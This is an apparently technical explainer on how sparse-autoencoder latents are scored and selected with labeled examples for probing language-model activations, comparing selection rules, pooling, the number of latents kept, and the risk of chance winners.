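# Choosing sparse-autoencoder latents for probing by their activations on labeled examples

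## What an SAE probe is and where the labels enter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a set of many thousands. Researchers train it on ordinary text without specifying what any direction should mean. An SAE probe is a classifier that takes the strengths of a handful of these directions as input and predicts something about the text, such as whether an email is spam. Researchers usually choose which directions to use by consulting labeled examples, such as emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam.

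An SAE probe is therefore partly unsupervised and partly supervised. When it outscores an ordinary classifier trained directly on the model's internal state, the advantage may come from the SAE, from using labels to choose the latents, or from poor tuning of the ordinary classifier.

### Activations and dense probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation vector, a list of $d$ numbers written here as $x$, with $d$ typically in the thousands. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a linear classifier to the activations of one layer at a time. They likened these probes to thermometers: a probe has trainable weights of its own, but fitting them leaves the model untouched. For a yes-or-no property the common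 choice is logistic regression,

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where fitting means finding the weights $\theta$ and offset $b$ that make the training labels probable, minus a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty charges for the sum of squared weights and shrinks them all. An L1 penalty charges for the sum of absolute values and drives many weights to exactly zero. A linear classifier on all $d$ numbers is a dense linear probe, the standard rival of an SAE probe.

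Many studies evaluate both by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ordering of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

### The sparse autoencoder

In its basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it, an SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

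$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D.$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It has a row in $W_E$, the direction along which the encoder measures $x$, and a column in $W_D$, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The learned directions together make up the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

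The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes total activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Neither term uses labels or rewards a latent for matching a human concept. Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will often produce latents that do match human concepts.

A trained SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents that are nonzero on a token. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE at OpenAI with a width of about 512,000 and an L0 of 64, so roughly one latent in 8,000 is active on an average token.

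Later designs change how latents get switched off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the penalty on $\lVert z \rVert_1$ rewards smaller values even when the same latents stay on. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the largest values on each token. BatchTopK sets the number of values to keep across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU zeroes values below a threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. The choice matters for probing because it determines the nonlinearity between the activations and the classifier.

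### From labeled texts to a test score

The usual pipeline has six steps.

1. Run the model on every labeled text and pass the activation vectors from one layer through the encoder.
2. Pool over tokens, so that each text has a single vector of latent values: those of the last token, or each latent's mean or maximum over the text.
3. Score every latent on the training texts, most often by its mean difference, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones, with the sign ignored.
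4. Keep the $k$ latents with the highest scores.
5. Fit a logistic regression on those $k$ numbers.
6. Measure accuracy or AUC on texts held out from all of the above.

Researchers carry out these steps in quite different ways. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) mainly use the last token in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a comparison across 113 datasets. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) try four kinds of pooling, including a softmax-weighted average over tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the pipeline to compare two kinds of SAE.

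| Study | Pooling | Latents kept ($k$) |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | mean | 1, 2, 5 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | last token; maximum in a side experiment | mainly 16 and 128 |
| Tillman and Mossing | maximum or last token | 1,000 |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | mean, maximum, last token, softmax-weighted | 1,024 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | mean or last token | 1, 20, 100 |

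The term "SAE probe" covers both probes on one latent and probes on a thousand, which are rather different. A person can look up what a single latent responds to and judge whether that fits the task. A probe on a thousand latents may have as many inputs as a dense probe on a small model.

### Every place where labels act

Labels have their most visible effect on the scores in step 3. If the same texts had different labels, the same SAE would yield a different set of latents. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about $2^{180}$ different sets of 16. Selecting one of them using labels is a kind of training, even though it adjusts no weights.

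This is easy to overlook when $k$ is 1. In that case, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) fits no classifier and uses the absolute activation of the single best latent as the prediction. The protocol is clean and confines selection to the training texts, but it still uses their labels to choose the latent from the entire dictionary.

In step 5, labels determine the classifier's weights and, usually, the penalty strength. Researchers also tend to use labels to choose $k$, the layer, the pooling rule and the SAE, by comparing how well the resulting probes classify. Tillman and Mossing swept over the number of latents, the penalty and the layer. Karvonen and colleagues tried mean and maximum pooling and kept the mean because it was slightly more accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer where their dense probes did best, then chose $k$ and the SAEs by average AUC on the test sets. They acknowledge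 that this slightly leaks test data, but defend it by saying they followed trends across many datasets, much as one might give a practitioner rules of thumb.

Researchers reuse such rules of thumb from earlier studies. Tyagi and Heimersheim study probes trained on as few as one positive example, and they set aside no validation data because someone with so few examples would have none to spare. For their spam experiment, they take the layer from Kantamneni and colleagues, and they cite the same study to justify using 1,024 latents. This is sensible, but it means that a probe with only a handful of positive examples of its own can depend on labels from more than a hundred other datasets.

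Only the dictionary remains free of labels, and its training data is still worth checking. Tillman and Mossing point out that an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues fine-tuned its SAE partly on data related to the classification problem. Such data need not be labeled, but a dictionary adapted to the task is no longer general-purpose.

The dense probe also uses labels to fit its weights, set its penalty and often choose its layer. The SAE probe has one more supervised step, selecting latents, and usually a few more settings to tune.

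### Where a gain can come from

The latents are a function of the activations. By a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, they cannot hold more information about the label $y$ than the activations do:

$$I(z; y) \le I(x; y).$$

A classifier could do better on $z$ than on $x$ if $z$ presents the information in a form that is easier for the classifier to use. Alain and Bengio point out that a later layer of a network adds no information about the input but may still suit a linear classifier better. They compare an image file of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code with the same file shown as a picture. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who had to react quickly could use only the picture.

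Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, say all linear classifiers. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest it achieves when given nothing. The usable information is the difference,

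$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

and processing can raise it. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it turns a text from which a reader can predict nothing into one that is easy to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it this way: a feature function creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

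For SAE probes this leaves four possible sources of a gain.

One is restriction. Suppose the encoder had no ReLU and both probes worked on the same single token. Write $e_i$ for the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $w_i$ for the classifier's weight on it. The SAE probe's score would then be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,(e_i \cdot x + b_i) + c = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i e_i\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant},$$

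which is a linear function of $x$ that the dense probe could have learned as well. Everything open to the SAE probe would be open to its rival, so with unlimited labels it could tie on expected log loss but never win. With few labels it could win, because a smaller set of options leaves less room for fitting accidents of the training data. This restriction has two authors. SAE training supplies the list of directions without labels, and the selection step then uses labels to cut the list to $k$. A gain from restriction is not yet a gain from the dictionary.

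The ReLU also lets the SAE probe compute things that no linear probe on $x$ can. For example, the sum of two latents that measure opposite directions is high when $x$ lies far out on either side and zero in between, which no single linear score can do. This advantage nearly vanishes for a single ReLU latent on a single token, because AUC depends only on the order of the examples, and the ReLU preserves that order except for tying everything below zero. However, Tillman and Mossing note that a TopK rule that keeps only 64 latents destroys some information, so they also probe pre-activations, the encoder's values before the TopK rule is applied.

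Pooling can also produce a gain. The information bound holds when both probes draw on the same tokens, but a probe that takes each latent's maximum over a long document uses hundreds of activation vectors, while a dense probe on the last token uses one. Pooling latents and activations the same way does not quite restore the bound, because pooled latents can keep information that pooled activations lose. Suppose the projection onto an encoder direction is +2 on one token and −2 on another, with no offset. The projection of the averaged activation vector is 0, but the latent's average is 1 because ReLU sets the −2 to 0 before averaging.

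The last possibility is that the baseline was weak, most plainly because its penalty strength was poorly chosen. In the software that Tillman and Mossing used, a parameter $C$ sets this strength, with smaller values meaning a stronger penalty. They tuned the two kinds of probe separately and settled on $C = 0.1$ for SAE latents and $C = 0.001$ for raw activations. If they had also used $C = 0.1$ for the probe on raw activations, its penalty would have been a hundred times too weak by their own tuning, and some of any apparent gain from SAE latents would have come from that mistake. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who hold out no validation data for tuning, fix $C$ at 1.0 for both. This treats the probes equally, but latents and activations come on different scales, so the same value may not suit both.

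### Why the restriction looked promising

The theory behind the case for few labels predates SAEs. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) considers problems in which only a few of many input coordinates matter. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant coordinates. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating all the inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged, as is true of logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the usual dense probe. For any such learner, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant coordinates in the worst case. The learner cannot favor the coordinate axes, so, as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains, it has to be equally efficient at finding every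 rotated version of the answer, including versions that involve all the coordinates.

Ng's lower bound does not cover regularized dense probes. According to *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012), the argument assumes a learner unaffected by the scale of its inputs, so it applies only to unregularized linear learning. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for logistic regression without this assumption. The bound assumes Gaussian inputs, more examples than dimensions, and yes-or-no labels drawn at random from a model in which $s$ of $d$ coordinates matter. With $n$ examples, every rotationally invariant learner has an excess loss of order at least $(d-1)/n$, while a simple method that treats coordinates separately achieves order $s \log d / n$. For $d = 4{,}000$ and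 $s = 5$, the numerators are about 4,000 and 41, leaving out constants that the theorem does not fix. The second numerator grows slowly with $d$, since going from 4,000 coordinates to a million raises $\log d$ only from 8.3 to 13.8.

Probing with only a few latents assumes that a few SAE latents are enough to represent the concept. No theorem guarantees this for concepts such as spam or dishonesty. If a concept is spread over hundreds of latents, keeping only 16 discards signal.

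Kantamneni and colleagues describe the hope that, if latents correspond to concepts, restricting a probe to them gives it a useful bias, which should help when labels are scarce or wrong, classes are unbalanced, or the test data have shifted. For wrong labels, a simple argument supports this hope. Flipping a random fraction $\rho$ of the labels in a balanced dataset shrinks every latent's expected mean difference by the same factor, $1 - 2\rho$, so the expected ranking doesn't change. For shifted data, the hope is that a latent that responds to spam in general, rather than to the habits of one company's email, should still work on text messages. Scarce labels are the practical worry in safety monitoring, where Tyagi and Heimersheim imagine a developer with perhaps one to three verified cases of a model misbehaving.

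The source of a gain matters because researchers use probing as evidence about SAEs themselves. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses against which to check an SAE, so Kantamneni and colleagues use performance on a practical task as an indirect test. If a gain comes from maximum pooling, it is evidence about the pooling rather than the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues use probes in a safer way, comparing SAEs with one another under a single selection rule, so that every SAE gets the same help from the labels. A comparison with a dense probe lacks this control. The absence of a gain is also ambiguous, because Kantamneni and colleagues allow that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

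The SAE of Tillman and Mossing also took 136 billion tokens of pre-training, which is hard to justify if a better-tuned logistic regression would have done as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) propose crossing several dictionaries with shared selection rules and adding dense probes that have the same labels and tuning budget. They write that until someone has varied these factors separately, it remains a hypothesis that the selection step causes the disagreements between studies.

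## Scoring latents on labeled examples and choosing how many to keep

Researchers usually choose $k$ latents by scoring each latent separately. The surest method would be to fit a probe on every possible set of $k$ latents and keep the best set, but there are far too many sets except in the smallest cases. Several scoring rules are in use, and even the top-scoring latent can differ between them.

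### From neurons to latents

Before sparse probing was used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to neurons, the units in a language model's feed-forward layers, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven Pythia models and more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French or a name belongs to an athlete, and fitted linear classifiers on at most $k$ neurons for each property. Earlier work had ranked neurons by mean difference, mutual information with the label, or weight in an L1-penalized probe. Gurnee and colleagues compared these rules and added slower ones, including a search that, given enough time, finds the provably best set for small $k$.

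One reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful is that the model applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so a neuron is not interchangeable with an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on two-word phrases such as "social security" in the early layers of a model with a billion parameters. They compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best units made by mixing all the neurons with a random matrix, and the real neurons predicted the phrases better.

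The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Its individual entries, called channels, have no special status, and a concept could lie along any direction. Training an SAE on the residual stream is an attempt to find the meaningful directions.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, carried the method over to SAE latents. They wanted to compare SAEs with one another, and reasoned that a good SAE should contain latents for familiar properties such as sentiment or language. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, fitted a logistic regression on every latent separately, and recorded the lowest loss for each task:

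$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK rule. The best latents beat the best residual-stream channels by a wide margin, and SAEs with more latents generally did better.

Both results partly reflect the selection step. Residual-stream channels are a weak baseline because there is no reason for a concept to line up with a single channel. There are also far fewer candidates among them. GPT-2 small has 768 channels, while one of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on it has 131,072 latents. The lowest loss tends to fall as candidates are added, even if the extra ones are no better on average, which also favors wider SAEs over narrower ones. Gao and colleagues also found that the loss on these tasks fell as SAE training went on, which is better evidence for the dictionary because training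 used no labels and the number of candidates stayed the same.

### Mean difference and the problem of scale

For latent $i$, write $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ for its average activation on the positive and negative training examples. The most common score is the absolute mean difference,

$$|\Delta_i| = |\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}|.$$

This rule requires the least computation because it needs only two averages per latent and no fitting. Kantamneni and colleagues used it for their 113 datasets, and *AbsTopK* (2025) uses it on 35 tasks to evaluate a new SAE design.

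The rule favors latents with large values. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who use it, acknowledge that it may prefer a latent with high activations that separates the classes badly to one with low activations that separates them well. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Latent A is active on every example, and its values are normally distributed with standard deviation 8 and a mean of 40 on positives and 36 on negatives. Latent B has the value 3 on 80% of positives and 2% of negatives, and is zero otherwise.

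A's mean difference is $40 - 36 = 4$ and B's is $3 \times (0.80 - 0.02) = 2.34$, so the rule prefers A. But A's two distributions overlap heavily. The difference between a random positive and a random negative value has mean 4 and standard deviation $8\sqrt{2}$, so A's AUC is $\Phi(4/(8\sqrt 2)) \approx 0.64$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For B, a positive example outscores a negative one when B is active on the positive and silent on the negative, and ties count half:

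$$0.80 \times 0.98 + \tfrac12(0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.98) = 0.89.$$

B is much the better classifier, and every other score in the table ranks it first.

| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute mean difference | 4 | 2.34 |
| Divided by mean nonzero activation | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.49 | 1.59 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Logistic loss (0.69 is chance, lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.32 |
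| Mutual information with the label, in bits | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Mean difference still has a sensible interpretation. In an SAE whose decoder directions all have length 1, $|\Delta_i|$ is how far the average reconstruction moves along direction $i$ between the two classes. Latent A accounts for more of that movement than latent B, but A is a poor classifier because its activation also varies a lot within each class.

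Ranking latents by raw mean difference causes trouble only when scales differ within one dictionary, since multiplying every latent by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. This can matter when researchers apply the rule to different kinds of dictionary. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies it to SAE latents and to components from two classical methods, independent component analysis (ICA) and principal component analysis (PCA). By convention, ICA gives every component the same variance, while PCA gives its first components much larger variances than its last. If a study keeps these conventions, raw mean difference is effectively normalized for ICA but not for PCA.

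### Two ways to normalize

One remedy is to divide $|\Delta_i|$ by $m_i$, the latent's mean nonzero activation. If the latent's mean activation when active is the same in both classes, this ratio is the absolute difference between its firing rates in the two classes. For B, that is $0.80 - 0.02 = 0.78$.

The other is to divide by the latent's standard deviation over all training examples, $\sigma_i$. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, do this by converting each latent to z-scores before taking the difference. The resulting ranking is the same as ranking latents by their absolute correlation with the label, because the squared correlation is

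$$r_i^2 = \pi(1-\pi)\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives. The F-statistic, which compares variation between classes with variation inside them, also gives the same ranking. With two classes and $n$ examples it equals $(n-2)\,r_i^2/(1-r_i^2)$, which rises whenever $r_i^2$ does.

The two remedies treat rare latents differently. If a latent is active on 2% of positives, always at the same strength, and never on negatives, dividing by its mean nonzero activation gives a score of 0.02. Dividing by its standard deviation gives 0.20, nearly half of A's score. The standard deviation therefore gives higher scores to latents that are precise but rarely active, which can be valuable in a set. With few labels, however, it also gives some latents high scores by chance. Among 16 balanced examples, a latent that happens to be active on just one scores about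 0.5, level with A.

Both remedies cost about as much as the raw difference, so computing time is no reason to avoid them.

### Scoring each latent as a classifier

A more direct approach is to measure how well each latent classifies on its own. Its AUC on the training examples is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = P(z_i^{+} > z_i^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(z_i^{+} = z_i^{-}),$$

where $z_i^{+}$ and $z_i^{-}$ are its values on a random positive and a random negative example. A latent that is active mainly on negatives has an AUC below 0.5 and is just as useful, so the score to rank by is the distance from 0.5. Computing it requires sorting the examples once per latent. Because only the order counts, scale has no effect.

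The logistic loss that Gao and colleagues used requires an iterative fit for every latent. The latent's scale doesn't affect this loss either, provided the fit has no penalty, because the weight adjusts to compensate. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a logistic regression on each latent of SAEs for image models to find the best latent for each class of object. It also finds latents that match known traits of *Heliconius* butterflies, using a score based on rank sums, from which AUC can also be calculated.

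AUC undervalues latents that are precise but rarely active. A latent that is active on 10% of positives and no negatives has perfect precision, but its AUC is only 0.55 because most positive-negative pairs are tied at zero.

Mutual information measures how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(z_i; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z_i),$$

where $H$ is entropy. It can detect relationships that the other rules miss, such as a latent that takes middling values on positives and extreme values on negatives. That is of limited use here, since a logistic regression on the latent couldn't exploit such a pattern either.

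The computing time depends on how researchers treat the latent's values. Gurnee and colleagues scored 1,024 neurons at a time. Estimating mutual information from the continuous values with a nearest-neighbor method took them about 32 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for mean difference. If the time grows in proportion, an SAE with 16,384 latents would need over eight minutes per dataset, or about 16 hours for 113 datasets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses only whether the latent is active, which is faster because each latent needs just a two-by-two table of counts. This discards the strength of the activation, so Latent A, which is practically always active, would score zero.

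### Rules that consider latents together

None of the rules so far account for what the other selected latents already provide. Suppose the dictionary also contains B′, a near copy of B, and latent C, which takes the value 3 on exactly the 20% of positives that B misses and is zero on everything else. C scores poorly, with a mean difference of 0.6 and an AUC of 0.60. With $k = 2$, raw mean difference keeps A and either B or B′. Every other rule keeps B and B′, whose joint AUC is still 0.89. Keeping B and C instead would raise the AUC to 0.99. Near copies may be common in wide SAEs, which can divide one concept among several latents.

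L1-penalized logistic regression considers the latents jointly. It fits one classifier on all of them, with a penalty of $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, and the latents whose weights are not zero form the selection. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them. To see which latents enter first, start with a $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero, and lower it gradually. The classifier then predicts $\pi$ for every example, and a weight leaves zero once the slope of the loss in its direction exceeds $\lambda$. With labels $y_j$ of 0 or 1, the size of that slope for latent $i$ is

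$$\left|\frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - \pi)\, z_{ij}\right| = \pi(1-\pi)\,|\Delta_i|.$$

On raw activations, L1 regression therefore first selects the latent with the largest absolute mean difference, so it chooses A before B, as the simple rule does. If researchers standardize the latents beforehand, it first selects the one with the largest normalized difference.

The methods diverge after that. Once a latent is in the classifier, the term $y_j - \pi$ becomes the error that remains on example $j$. A copy of a latent already in use can correct little of this error, while a latent like C, active on exactly the positives that the classifier gets wrong, can correct a lot. The bias toward latents with large values remains, because the penalty applies to weights and these latents need only small weights. Used alone, A has an ideal weight of about 0.06 and B has one of about 1.76, so the penalty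 on B is 28 times as large.

The penalty also shrinks the weights that it doesn't set to zero. *Beyond SAEs* explains that in sparse coding, a related problem, the penalty keeps favoring smaller coefficients even after the method has found the right directions. Refitting the weights of the selected latents without the penalty removes this shrinkage. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for SAE probes. They varied $\lambda$ until the number of active latents was close to the $k$ they wanted, then fitted an unpenalized classifier on those latents. When labels are scarce, the chosen latents may separate the training classes perfectly. Larger weights then always reduce the loss, so the unpenalized refit has no finite solution. A mild L2 penalty prevents this.

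L1 selection can also be unstable, since a small change in the data may swap one latent for its near copy. Feldman and colleagues therefore rank latents by persistence. Their purpose was not classification but finding aspects of language that might influence readers, such as what makes a comment at a city council meeting seem civil. They first kept the 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 latents with the largest z-scored differences and fitted an L1-penalized regression, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. They didn't rely on the weights of a single fit, because these are biased and change with the number of latents included. They used each latent's median position across the fits:

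$$\text{persistence rank}_i = \operatorname{median}_f\,\big(\text{rank of } |w_i| \text{ in fit } f\big).$$

This requires fitting several cross-validated regressions. It favors latents that matter regardless of which other latents are included, and it works against near-duplicates that alternate in the top ranks. That is a reasonable trade-off for a list of hypotheses that people will read, as in their study, but it may not be for building the best classifier, because a concept can drop off the list when two latents represent it equally well.

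### Attribution to a dense probe

Another rule starts from a dense probe with trained weights $\theta$. Write $d_i$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $\varepsilon$ for the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The gap between the dense probe's average scores on the two classes is then

$$\theta \cdot (\bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-}) = \sum_i (\theta \cdot d_i)\,\Delta_i + \theta \cdot (\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}).$$

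Each latent's score is the absolute value of its term in the sum, $|(\theta \cdot d_i)\,\Delta_i|$. Given the probe, computing this score takes one dot product per latent. The equation holds exactly for the last token and for averages over tokens, but not for maximum pooling.

This score no longer depends on how an SAE divides a contribution between a latent and its decoder direction, so doubling the latent's activations and halving the direction does not change the score. It still measures a latent's share of the gap rather than its reliability. In the example, B outranks A only if the dense probe's weights align with B's direction at least 1.7 times as strongly as with A's.

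The rule's main limitation is that the latents it selects reproduce what the dense probe has learned, including any spurious pattern in its training data. They can help explain the dense probe, but an SAE probe built from them is not an independent alternative to it. If the SAE probe does better, the likely reason is that dropping the other latents removed noise from the dense probe's solution.

### Whether the choice of rule matters

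Gurnee and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison, though they studied neurons rather than SAE latents. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) with recall (the share of positive examples that are flagged). The figures below are averages over models and properties, each taken at the best-scoring layer.

| Rule | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
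|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-penalized regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The rules hardly differ at $k = 1$. L1 regression comes last there, because the neuron with the largest weight in a joint fit need not be the best on its own, but it leads at $k = 8$, 1.6 points ahead of mean difference. This fits the example of latents B and C, where accounting for overlap helps only when choosing more than one latent. The F-statistic ranks neurons in the same order as the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. Its scores are nearly identical to those of the plain mean difference, which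 suggests that normalizing made little difference for neurons.

However, the comparison understates how much the rules can differ. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, or one in 16 in the largest model. For the optimal search, they kept only 50. Every rule therefore chose from neurons already selected by mean difference. On an SAE, such a shortlist could exclude latent B if enough large-valued latents had differences above 2.34, and ranking the shortlist by AUC could not recover it. The optimal search also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached.

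The largest gap in the table is between random neurons and all the others. Using labels to choose a single neuron raises F1 from 0.573 to at least 0.818, without a learned dictionary. If a probe on one chosen SAE latent scores far above a probe on a random latent, much of the difference may likewise come from using labels to choose the latent.

There is less evidence for SAE latents. In a study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues found that mean difference and L1 selection with a refit generally performed alike for $k$ up to 50. Tyagi and Heimersheim credit Kantamneni and colleagues with finding that normalized selection improves results when $k$ is below 32, while the raw difference is good enough above that. They give no figures, and the documentation of *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the packaged code of that study, doesn't describe a normalized option. The claim is still plausible, because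 choosing A over B lowers AUC by 0.25 at $k = 1$, but at $k = 128$ both latents are probably selected and the classifier can give A a small weight.

Smith and colleagues' result is also consistent with this. L1 regression on raw latents first selects the latent that the mean-difference rule ranks highest, so agreement between the two methods is little evidence of how either compares with a scale-free one. For probes on a few latents, a normalized difference or AUC is safer and takes almost no extra computation.

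### How many latents to keep

Kantamneni and colleagues plotted test AUC on all their datasets as $k$ doubled from 1 to 512, using one SAE with about 131,000 latents. AUC rose with $k$ on almost every dataset, usually smoothly but sometimes in a jump. A jump between $k = 4$ and $k = 8$, for example, means that one of the latents ranked fifth to eighth made a large difference, either by itself or in combination with the others. If it did so by itself, a better scoring rule would have ranked it higher.

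Tyagi and Heimersheim read these results as showing that the gains begin to taper off around $k = 512$, and chose $k = 1{,}024$ to give their SAE probe a strong chance of performing well. The largest value plotted was 512, so the curves don't show where the gains end. The curves also come from datasets with plentiful labels, and the best $k$ may be smaller with only a few dozen examples.

Gurnee and colleagues found that, in tests on two-word phrases, loss fell steadily as they added neurons and then stopped falling at a visible kink. They think it plausible that the kink marks how many neurons the model uses to represent the phrase. When probe performance rises smoothly up to 512 latents, there is no such kink, and choosing $k$ is a compromise between accuracy and legibility. A person can check a list of 16 latents but not one of 128 or more, although the probe usually performs better with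 the longer list.

The choice of $k$ also changes what a good score is evidence for. A high score at $k = 1$ supports the strong claim that the dictionary contains a latent close to the concept, and precision and recall help show how close. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high precision with low recall may indicate a unit that represents something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns rather than French, while low precision with high recall may indicate a unit that represents something broader or has several meanings. At $k = 16$, a high score supports the claim that a short list of latents makes up the concept. At $k = 1{,}000$, it shows only that a classifier can work out the label from the latents. This was already true of the raw activations, so the score is no longer evidence that the dictionary has isolated anything.

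If we ignore the ReLU, a probe on $k$ latents can use any direction that is a weighted sum of their $k$ encoder directions. If those directions were random in a space of $d$ dimensions, their best approximation to a given target direction would capture on average a share $k/d$ of its squared length. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B, the main model Kantamneni and colleagues used, have 3,584 entries. Sixteen random directions would therefore capture on average 0.4% of the target's squared length, 128 would capture 3.6%, and 1,024 would capture 29%. With 3,584, they would capture all of it, so the probe could use any direction in the activation space.

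Even these shares understate how well a probe can do with arbitrary units, because activations usually carry the same information in many directions. The choice of units matters less as $k$ grows. In the table of neuron results, the advantage of mean difference over random selection falls from 0.26 at $k = 1$ to about 0.14 at $k = 8$.

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for neurons that detect falsehoods, using a dataset of true and false factual statements. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about $k = 1{,}024$ neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer. They concluded that the probe was probably detecting confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself, which the high accuracy alone would not have revealed.

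Needing many latents doesn't prove that a dictionary is bad either. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash and Josh, who co-wrote the 113-dataset study, imagines an ideal SAE that has found every basic feature the model uses. A complex property, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another, might still be a combination of many such features. A probe on 16 latents would then fail even with this ideal dictionary. A poor score at small $k$ can mean that the SAE missed the concept, that the concept is composite, or that the scoring rule overlooked the right latent.

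A probe can also use fewer latents than the stated $k$. Tyagi and Heimersheim select 1,024 latents and then fit the classifier with an L1 penalty, expecting only a few of them to matter. The penalty uses the labels to select among the latents a second time, and may leave far fewer than 1,024 nonzero weights. The documentation example for *SAE Probes Benchmark* likewise combines an L1 penalty with $k = 1$ and $k = 16$. To judge whether a person could interpret such a probe, readers need the number of nonzero weights as well as $k$.

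## Avoiding chance winners and leaked test data

Every scoring rule ranks some latent first, even when no latent is related to the label. With thousands of candidates and a handful of labeled texts, the top latent can score very well by chance. Testing it on texts that were not used to choose latents will reveal this.

### How often luck produces a perfect latent

Take 10 positive texts, 10 negative texts and a continuous score that is unrelated to the label. The positives can occupy $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ equally likely sets of places in the ranking. Two of these separate the classes perfectly, with all the positives at the top or all at the bottom. If an SAE's latents behaved like independent scores of this kind, the expected number of perfect separators would be

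$$131{,}072 \times \frac{2}{184{,}756} \approx 1.4, \qquad 1{,}048{,}576 \times \frac{2}{184{,}756} \approx 11$$

for an SAE with about 131,000 latents and one with about a million. A genuine spam latent would have to compete with these.

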